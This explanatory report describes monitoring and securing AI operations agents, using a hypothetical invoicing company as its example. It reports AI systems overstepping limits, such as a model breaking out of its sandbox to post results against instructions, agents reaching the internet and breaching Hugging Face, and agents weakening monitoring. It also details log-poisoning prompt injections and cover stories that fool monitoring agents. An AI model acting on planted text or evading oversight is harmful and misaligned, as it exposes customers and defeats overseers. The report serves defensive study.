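Every report raises an automatic alert, which starts a new copy of the diagnosis agent under the account for automatic incidents. That account can read all of tenant B's invoices. Each copy stays well below the limit of 500 invoices per session, and listing affected records is part of its normal work. Together, the 40 copies put 10,000 invoices where the user can read them. The separation between tenants does not fail, because tenant A's data is not involved.

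To detect this, the monitor has to total invoices by the person whose report started the work, because a total for each agent would show 40 small, normal sessions. The trace must therefore record who wrote the report as well as the account the agent ran under.

Agents can also jointly cause harm without an attacker. The remediation agent might raise the export service's connection limit to fix slow exports for tenant A, which slows searches for tenant B. It then lowers the limit in response to a second incident, and exports slow down again. By morning it could have made 20 edits, each within the permitted range and in response to a real alert, while both tenants had poor service all night. A rule that counts reversals of the same setting across incidents would catch the cycle after two or three edits.

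Comparing every agent with every other soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. A monitor can more easily group actions by something they share, such as the person who started them, the tenant, the setting they change or the place they send data. It can do much of this with identifiers and counts, without reading tenants' text.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most companies about monitoring agents at work, though nearly all of the results come from OpenAI itself. Its July 2026 account describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access,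 and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation.

After this and the split-token case, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is quick, but the user wants the task finished and may not be the best judge of whether the agent is going too far.

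OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It does not give the number of tasks, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

The severity ratings are also OpenAI's. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. On the invoicing company's production machines, the same command could have stopped the export service for both tenants. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, but a monitor's records wouldn't include any that it missed.

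Monitoring also had gaps in coverage. Diario TI notes that the Hugging Face intrusion began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider, multi-stage system. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

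By 29 October, when the company published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how a case moves through them:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear.
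2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier history and run code in isolation.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before alerting a person.

The random sample only slowly addresses the main weakness of staged review. In the example with a million actions, the first detector misses one harmful action every two days, so a 5% sample would include one of these about every 40 days. Sampling works much better against a type of harm that the detector never recognises. If that type occurred ten times a day, the sample would include a case about every two days.

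The system covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This traffic skips the probes and goes to the language model, which reviews it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which matters for an agent that works for hours without ending its turn.

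False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use the results. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can trigger a call to staff at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach staff during business hours, and OpenAI has switched off such calls for internal Codex traffic. If the monitor flags a coding agent at night, staff may therefore not review the alert until later.

In September, a model reached the internet from an isolated training environment. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face intrusion. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened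 when it ran the replay. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay, and OpenAI gives no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system and found gaps in its coverage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that agents have also weakened parts of the monitoring.

The invoicing company can't assume that its model provider will watch its agents this closely. OpenAI monitors outside use only for models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, and only when they use tools through one of its programming interfaces. It doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but they have to set this up.

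### Pausing an agent during a repair

Once an alert arrives, the company can respond in several ways:

| Response | What changes | Delay | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | The engineer investigates | Minutes, or until morning | The agent carries on |
| Pause | The agent sends no new commands | Seconds | A repair may stop halfway |
| Reduce permissions | The policy engine allows reading but refuses changes | Until the next command | A persistent agent may look for another route |
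| Revoke the token | Services reject the agent's requests | Up to 18 seconds in the earlier example | A service that misses the signal still accepts the token |
| Isolate | The mesh blocks the agent's connections | Seconds, if the proxies also close open connections | The agent can no longer undo its own work |

These delays begin only after detection. If the remediation agent sends a command every two seconds, it could send 540 commands in the 18 minutes between the September breach and the start of human review. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. Hong distinguishes checks that block a command before it runs from monitors that flag it afterwards, and only a blocking check can prevent a single destructive command. Monitoring is more useful against harm that builds up over many steps.

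An automatic pause shortens the delay but turns every false alarm into an interruption. Suppose the remediation agent stops new exports, changes a database setting, restarts the export service and then allows exports again. A pause after the first step leaves both tenants without exports until somebody resumes the work. If a false pause costs $C$, a harmful sequence costs $H$, and a fraction $p$ of alerts is genuine, pausing is worthwhile when

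$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

If the harm is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds about 1%. In the earlier calculation, $p$ was 0.94% for alerts on single actions, just below this threshold, and 49% for alerts on whole sessions, well above it. The threshold applies only if the pause comes in time to prevent the harm.

Resuming a paused agent is also risky because, as Hong points out, a service may already have carried out a request while the program that sent it is still waiting for confirmation. Suppose the remediation agent asks the deployment tools to lower the connection limit by 20 and is paused before it receives the reply. The tools have already lowered the limit from 60 to 40. If the agent repeats the request when it resumes, the limit falls to 20. A request to set the limit to 40 would be safe to repeat.

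Hong's design gives each intended change a number that stays the same when an agent retries it, so the system can check whether the change has already been made. The evidence for the design comes from 28 synthetic runs reported in a draft, eight of which tested lost replies. The runs used mock services and tested each configuration once per condition, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would fail in production.

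The invoicing company could divide each repair into steps and mark where it is safe to stop. An ordinary alert would pause the agent at the next safe point, and a critical one would stop it immediately. The deployment tools should store the instructions for undoing each step and run them under their own identity. An engineer could then reopen exports even after revoking the agent's token and cutting its connections.

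## What happens when a monitoring agent reads text that an attacker wrote?

The invoicing company's monitoring agent works from telemetry, some of which outsiders write. When a web request fails, the service usually logs the input that caused the failure, because an engineer may need it to find the fault. The input might be a mistyped username or the address of a page that doesn't exist. The sender chose that text and often didn't need an account to get it into the log.

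An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to hope that an agent opens it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers don't have this problem with logs. A service records attempted break-ins by design, so one request can carry both the attack and text meant to mislead the agent that investigates it.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, showed how such text can lead to a change in production. At the invoicing company, the attack would go like this:

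1. A user at tenant B sends the export service a request that fails. One field contains a false explanation of the failure and a suggested repair.
2. The service writes an error to its log and includes the field.
3. Many such errors set off an alert, and the triage agent opens an incident.
4. The diagnosis agent reads the log. The explanation seems to fit the errors, so the agent repeats it in its report.
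5. The remediation agent makes the suggested repair, which might replace a program with an older version that the attacker knows how to break into.

The monitoring agent is badly placed to object, because it reads the same log, where the repair appears to match the fault.

The attacker's planted text gives the agent an easy way to finish its task, rather than an instruction to abandon it. Agents in the experiments often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details of their own. One agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. An engineer who had to approve the repair would then see a specific, apparently well-researched report.

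Pasquini and colleagues tried the attack on a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service, all built for testing. They combined these with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

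The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not any system would have carried it out. A separate language model judged whether the proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 judgments it checked by hand. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both old now, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for current agents.

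The more lasting result is that false explanations worked where standard prompt injections failed. The team replaced the explanations with ten standard injections, which order a model to ignore its instructions, and ran each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the runs.

A company that tests its agents only with familiar prompt injections could therefore pass its tests and still be vulnerable. The downgrade also had the highest success rate of the three harmful repairs, at 93%, probably because it looks most like ordinary incident work. This is a risk for the invoicing company, whose policy engine may allow rollbacks to recent releases without human approval. Limiting rollbacks to the last three releases helps, unless one of them has a flaw the attacker can exploit.

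### Recognising an attack and still acting on it

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 attacks embedded in cloud logs, error reports and build output, and on ten harmless records for comparison. Each model handled each record five times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 160 attack trials per model per set. A test program intercepted the models' commands, so none of them ran.

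These are the results when the instructions said that the model could investigate and fix problems:

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
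| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged most of the attacks and never issued a planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 31 of the 160 trials. Shah attributes these commands to the influence of the planted text. The last column supports that, since Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records.

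The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 is less clear because the model issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on attacks. Opus used the planted command in 14 of its 25 dangerous trials, so the attack clearly caused those. In the other 11, Opus may only have been quick to make changes.

An agent can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. When an agent flags planted text, the invoicing company's policy engine should therefore withdraw that agent's write access for the rest of the session.

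Telling the models to report their findings and not carry out any repairs greatly reduced how often they issued the planted command. Seven of the eight models issued it in fewer than 2% of trials, and four of those never did, but Llama still issued it in 30%. Removing the write tools is more reliable than asking a model not to use them. Neither measure makes the diagnosis trustworthy. Shah counted commands and not recommendations, so a model that never issued the command could still have written the attacker's repair into its report, as the agents in the 180 trials did.

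Shah wrote the attacks by hand and used fixed patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, so the exact percentages depend on those choices. The test agent could also run any command, so agents with narrower tools should do less damage.

### Keeping the monitor quiet

The invoicing company's monitoring agent can't change production, but an attacker can gain a lot by making it overlook something. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst. The model had to label events as harmful or harmless, summarise them, or recommend a response.

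Researchers planted four kinds of text in artificial logs: direct orders, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and text that looked encoded. They also compared four ways of presenting the logs to the model. The first had no defence and put the raw fields in the prompt. The second put each field between labels and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two added either a filter that removed suspicious phrases or a short list of permitted answers. The experiment covered 48 combinations in total, each with 120 malicious log entries.

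The average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with permitted answers. But this average includes direct orders and encoded text, which rarely worked, and an attacker would choose something better. The first three rows below give the success rate of the best attack on each task:

| Task | No defence | Labels | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
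| Label the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Average over all tasks and attacks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Models were most vulnerable when writing summaries. A summary has to leave things out, so planted text can succeed without making the model say anything obviously false. In the 96% case, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but none explicitly called the event harmless. A second program that searched them for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

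Restricting the model to two answers helped less than one might expect. If a false claim of authority has already changed the model's judgement, the model can pick the wrong answer as easily as write it out. The test covers one small model and artificial logs, and differences of less than about nine points between cells could be due to chance.

Newer models resist direct orders well, but they still accept some false claims. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The models read security alerts and closed those they judged harmless. Fixed instructions planted in the logs caused flash-lite to close one case but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

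Canale then had another model write cover stories, such as a claim that the suspicious activity was approved maintenance. This simulated attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked before trying again. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack cases even without a cover story. The first cover story worked on 17% of the remaining 24, and three more attempts did not raise that rate. Against flash-lite, the success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 56% within eight attempts.

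These cover stories can work even when a model follows the usual advice to treat log fields as data and not as instructions, because the model can treat a false maintenance record as data and still rely on it as accurate.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Tenet demonstrated this kind of attack on agents connected to Cloudflare, which protects websites, and to Datadog and Sentry, which collect telemetry. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the planted instructions reached the agent through the record of a blocked request.

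In the Cloudflare demonstration, the firewall blocked the attacker's request and logged the text. An agent later read the log and pointed the company's domain at the attacker. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. A monitor that relied on the agent's report would have recorded the repair as successful.

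With Datadog and Sentry, an attacker could send false errors straight to the telemetry service, because many websites expose the keys that their pages use to report errors. Tenet counted more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry keys, according to SC Media. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. The invoicing company should therefore keep errors that browsers report separate from errors that its own servers record, and give the browser reports less weight.

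The Datadog attack worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never issued a planted command in Shah's tests. The two results are compatible. Shah's 160 trials suggest a true success rate below about 2.3% for those attacks, but Tenet used different text and a different agent, and one success shows only that an attack is possible.

All the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes an attack in which poisoned telemetry leads an operations agent to start a privileged container and ransomware takes down a coffee company's online shop. This attack also appears to be a demonstration and not a real incident.

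An example closer to ordinary use is a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that copied text from incoming connections into its logs without cleaning it. Eye Security, which investigated the flaw, found that the assistant recognised a test injection and refused to act on it. The developers still fixed the flaw by cleaning and shortening the text before logging it, according to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*.

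None of these accounts describes a confirmed attack on a company's live systems. That is only some reassurance, because such an attack would be easy to miss. Its main trace would be an ordinary error followed by an apparently ordinary repair.

### Removing the text before an agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which takes users' text out of telemetry before it reaches the agent. It needs some preparation:

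1. A program sends requests containing a harmless marker to every part of the application it can find.
2. It searches the resulting telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is a place where an attacker could put text.
3. A language model writes a pattern that separates the user's text from the rest of each entry, and software tests the pattern. Telemetry with a strict format doesn't need the language model for this.

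Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares incoming entries with these patterns and replaces the user's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the diagnosis agent can still detect that one username appears in 40 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

The preparation produced 228 patterns for the three test applications. The team then repeated its attacks, and none succeeded. On ordinary faults with no attacker, the agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

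The attack result is strong, but it covers only an attacker who didn't adapt to the defence. The test of usefulness is weaker. Its 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and neither depended on anything a customer had typed. On five of the tasks, the agent failed every run even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show whether the defence made the agent less useful.

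Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the preparation might miss an entry point and that some logs are too irregular for a pattern to capture. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools can also get around the defence. A more routine problem for the invoicing company is that a new release may add an error message that matches no pattern, in which case the user's text reaches the agent unchanged. The company should repeat the preparation for each release and hold back free text from any entry that AIOpsShield doesn't recognise.

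### When the user's text is the evidence

AIOpsShield depends on the assumption that users' text is rarely needed to explain a fault. This seems reasonable for a full disk or a bad deployment. But if a tenant's exports fail only when a customer's name contains an unusual character, replacing the name with a label such as "User#12" would hide the cause.

The assumption is much less safe for an agent that looks for attackers. If someone types a malicious database command into a search box, that command is the evidence of the attack. With the command removed, the monitoring agent sees only a failed search. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against security monitoring too, but their defence is harder to apply there.

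The company could have ordinary code describe the text it removes. The code might report to the diagnosis agent that the customer's name has 61 characters and includes an emoji, and to the monitoring agent that a search matched a known attack signature. If that isn't enough, a separate model with no tools or memory could read the original text and choose an answer from a fixed list. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that this model would still be wrong fairly often under attack, so the company should use its answer to start investigations but never to close them.

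Provenance labels, which record where each piece of text came from, preserve more of the evidence. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) divide cloud records into fields that the provider generates and fields that the client supplies. For example, the provider identifies the credential that made a request, while the client chooses the name of a file. They recommend limiting the length of client-supplied text, marking it clearly, and storing it raw, away from the software that links events.

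Pandey and Bhujang's system links events using only the identity, credential, source address and resource that the provider recorded, so an attacker can't disguise one session as several by inventing file names. They say their prototype doesn't implement the other protections, so there is no evidence yet of how well the full scheme works. They did test simple labels, but the best attack still misled 75% of summaries.

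Labels are probably more useful to the policy engine than to the language model. The engine could block a rollback unless the company's deployment history shows a release shortly before the errors began. It could also prevent the monitoring agent from pausing a repair based solely on text that a customer typed. Otherwise, an attacker could use a false alarm to stop the remediation agent during a real outage.

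### Filtering what goes in and checking what comes out

Filters that scan incoming text for prompt injection did very badly on logs, though many companies will prefer to buy one. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's Bedrock filter didn't inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters and found that two caught nothing and the third caught 15%.

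The filters seem to have failed because of the log format, since Shah found that they caught the same attacks when the text appeared on its own. Surrounded by timestamps and error codes, a planted repair looks like the notes engineers leave for each other. Attackers can also split their text across several log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report that this worked 76.4% of the time, because a filter that checks entries one at a time never processes the text as a whole.

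Karanjai and colleagues got better results from several defences together. Attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average with no protection. Input filters, stronger instructions and checks on the output left 8.4%. That is a large improvement, but sending another failed request costs an attacker almost nothing. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

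$$1 - (1 - 0.084)^{10} \approx 58\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and models seem to differ a lot in how much repeated attempts help the attacker. In Canale's test, repeated attempts more than doubled the attacker's success against flash-lite but didn't increase it against Gemini 4.

An output check examines the command an agent is about to issue. This is easier than filtering input, because it doesn't require judging whether an explanation is true. A request to give an account administrator rights is dangerous however convincing the reason for it. Shah recommends approving read commands automatically, blocking general shell commands and changes to permissions, and asking a person about other changes. Shah reports that checking commands was partly successful but gives no detection rate, so the case for output checks rests more on this reasoning than on measurement.

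An output check will pass a harmful repair that looks routine, such as a rollback to a vulnerable release. It also can't help when the attacker wants the monitoring agent to do nothing, since there is no command to examine. Read-only tools stop a deceived agent from changing production, but not from missing an attack or writing a false report.

Canale addresses the risk of suppressed alerts by limiting which ones Gemini 4 may close. Rules and statistical baselines first give each alert a risk score from 0 to 1. Alerts that score 0.9 or more go straight to a person. Gemini 4 assesses the rest and can close an alert only if it reports at least 90% confidence.

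In three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. A person would have received alerts about 102 of those whatever Gemini 4 decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In an earlier test, where Gemini 4 judged every alert without these limits, it lost 12 of 39 detected attacks even though the test included no planted text.

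An attacker writing cover stories for this system made Gemini 4 close the targeted alert in two of seven cases. Both attacks still reached a person, because each had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't influence. But Gemini 4 lost four attacks in three further simulated periods. The simulation's logs were also unusually complete, and the system detected only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back when tuning the rules.

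The invoicing company can adopt the same division of labour without Canale's software. A rule that counts how many invoices one person's reports have exposed should wake the engineer directly, and the monitoring agent should not be able to cancel that alert. The agent can then read suspicious text and raise its own alerts, and an attacker who deceives it can at most suppress those extra alerts and the low-risk ones it may close.

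## Who monitors the monitoring agents?

The invoicing company's monitoring agent reads both tenants' telemetry and all the other agents' messages, and it can pause the remediation agent mid-repair. An attacker who controls it can read customers' data, prolong an outage and hide other attacks. Its failures are also easy to miss. Customers complain when the remediation agent breaks because exports stop, but if the monitoring agent breaks overnight, the engineer gets no alerts, just as when everything is working.

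Monitoring failures can last for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations because a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

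The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a critical letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, rather than an internal alarm, but it doesn't prove Casar's claim.

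A monitor can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check:

| Failure | Example at the invoicing company | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops running | Its process hangs at 01:00 | Heartbeats, with an alarm on silence |
| An attacker deceives it | A false maintenance note persuades it to dismiss an alert | Seeded test incidents |
| Someone alters its rules or logs | The limit of 500 invoices per session becomes 50,000 | Hash-linked logs under another administrator |
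| It shares a blind spot with what it watches | It accepts the same false explanation as the diagnosis agent | A different model, data source or method |

### Heartbeats and alarms on silence

A monitoring agent that has stopped can't report its own failure, so the second-level monitor has to raise the alarm. Suppose the agent sends that monitor a heartbeat every 60 seconds, and the monitor wakes the engineer if 180 seconds pass without one. The alarm then comes two to three minutes after the agent stops, with the longest delay if it stops just after a heartbeat.

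In the system Hong describes, a screen shows operators when each program last reported. This helps during an investigation, but nobody may be watching the screen at 02:00.

A program can also keep sending heartbeats while its main task is stuck. The monitoring agent should therefore include in each heartbeat the number of the last telemetry entry it processed. The telemetry store can send its latest entry number directly to the second-level monitor. If the store has reached entry 88,400 and the agent has reached 61,200, the agent is 27,200 entries behind, even though its heartbeats arrive on time.

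These numbers don't reveal an agent whose actions never reach the telemetry store. OpenAI's monitoring had this gap before August 2026, because it did not cover every run that used tools. Its monitors' heartbeats would still have looked normal. The invoicing company can look for such agents by comparing those that hold SPIRE identities with those whose actions the monitor has recently read. An agent that has an identity but no recently read actions is running unmonitored.

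### Seeded test incidents

A deceived or compromised monitor can keep sending heartbeats and processing entries. To find out whether it still recognises harm, the company can plant incidents whose correct answer it already knows:

1. An engineer who doesn't maintain the monitoring agent writes a harmful sequence of actions, such as 40 sessions that each list 250 invoices from an invented tenant.
2. A test program adds the sequence to the telemetry at a random time, in the same format as real entries. None of the actions takes place.
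3. The second-level monitor, which holds the secret list of tests, records whether the monitoring agent raised an alert and how long it took.
4. The second-level monitor marks the incident as a test, and the company excludes it from the agents' behavioural baselines.

Some of the planted incidents should include text that offers an innocent explanation for the activity, because an agent that recognises an undisguised attack may still miss one that comes with a cover story. A few alerts should also go all the way to the engineer's phone, preferably in office hours, to check that the paging service works.

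Suppose the monitoring agent catches all 60 seeded incidents. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a fraction $m$ of such incidents, independently of one another, the chance of catching all 60 is $(1-m)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the agent misses fewer than about one in 20 incidents. A single miss among the 60 would raise this upper bound to 7.7%, and bringing it below 1% would take 299 incidents without a miss. At two tests a week, 60 incidents take 30 weeks and 299 take almost three years. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the company changes the model or prompt, so the company should also keep its old tests and replay them all before it releases a new version.

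The bound applies only to incidents like the seeded ones. If all 60 involve reading too many invoices, it doesn't cover an agent that slowly weakens security settings. Sixty near-copies of one attack also provide much less evidence than the formula implies, because a monitoring agent that catches one will probably catch the rest.

Anthropic's pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the evaluation incidents. The company has since added tests that target the same behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should help catch a repeat, but passing them is weak evidence that a model won't fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

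### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Investigators rely on the audit log to learn what a failed monitor did, so an attacker has good reason to change it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) found that the open-source assistant OpenClaw kept its audit log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logger for agents that puts the hash of each entry into the next one. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the entry's hash is

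$$h_i = H(e_i \parallel h_{i-1}),$$

where $\parallel$ means joining the two pieces of data. Three entries from the 02:00 incident might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:07, diagnosis agent sends its report | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:31, remediation agent sets the limit to 40 | 7c1e | a94b |
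| 3 | 02:33, monitoring agent closes the alert | a94b | 03df |

At 02:34, the second-level monitor copies the latest hash, 03df, into the oversight domain. An attacker then tries to hide the change to the limit:

1. The attacker edits entry 2 so that the limit appears to have stayed at 60. The entry's hash changes from a94b to e520.
2. Entry 3 still contains a94b, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch.
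3. The attacker replaces a94b with e520 in entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 03df to b816. The chain is consistent again.
4. The second-level monitor compares b816 with its saved copy, 03df, and raises an alarm.

Without the saved copy, the attacker would have succeeded at step 3. The copy has to be stored where production administrators can't write to it, since the attacker may be using one of their accounts. A saved hash can't restore the original entries, so the company also needs a second copy of the log in write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Ge also recommends write-once storage.

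The chain can't prove that an entry is true. If a compromised monitoring agent writes "no suspicious activity", the chain preserves that false statement. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their logger can't guarantee the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine. The chain also can't prove that the log is complete, because an action that never reached the logger leaves no gap. The attacker can also rewrite any entries added since the last outside copy, which is a good reason to make copies often.

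Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write that an attacker might flood the logger with events or steer an agent onto a channel that nobody records. Their design assumes that no operator can rewrite the stored logs, so a company that adopts it has to ensure this separately.

A hash chain adds little processing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a million actions a day would add less than a minute of processing and about half a gigabyte. In tests on artificial workloads, their logger detected every edit, deletion and reordering, though that follows mostly from the mathematics. It can also publish hashes on a public blockchain, for organisations that don't trust each other's records. According to their analysis, write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, so the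 invoicing company doesn't need the blockchain.

The logger can also encrypt each event's content with a separate key and chain only the hashes, which would suit this case better. The company could then give tenant A's auditor the keys to three events without exposing anything about tenant B.

Hashes can also protect the monitor's rules. The oversight domain can store a hash of the approved prompt, rules and limits, and raise an alarm when the running version differs. But a monitoring agent may lose a rule even if nobody edits the file. An agent that works all night has to condense its context to save space, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which this step kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The agent could start the night with an instruction to report every change to logging and lose it by 04:00. The company should keep the rules outside the text that the agent condenses,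 and use ordinary code to check that they are still in the prompt.

### Two monitors that miss the same things

Suppose the company runs two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful incidents, and investigates when either one raises an alert. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of incidents. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks on the same input. Let $m_i$ be the miss rate of monitor $i$ and $s_i = \sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}$ the standard deviation of its misses. If the misses have correlation $r$, the joint miss rate is

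$$m_1 m_2 + r\,s_1 s_2.$$

Here both standard deviations are 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 gives $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 5.5\%$. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second check but doesn't eliminate it. The second monitor still nearly halves the number of missed incidents, but 5.5 times as many incidents get past both monitors as the company would expect if it assumed the monitors' errors were independent.

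Language models' mistakes do seem to overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

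All nine models used as judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. Five judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the last four added only 0.2. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

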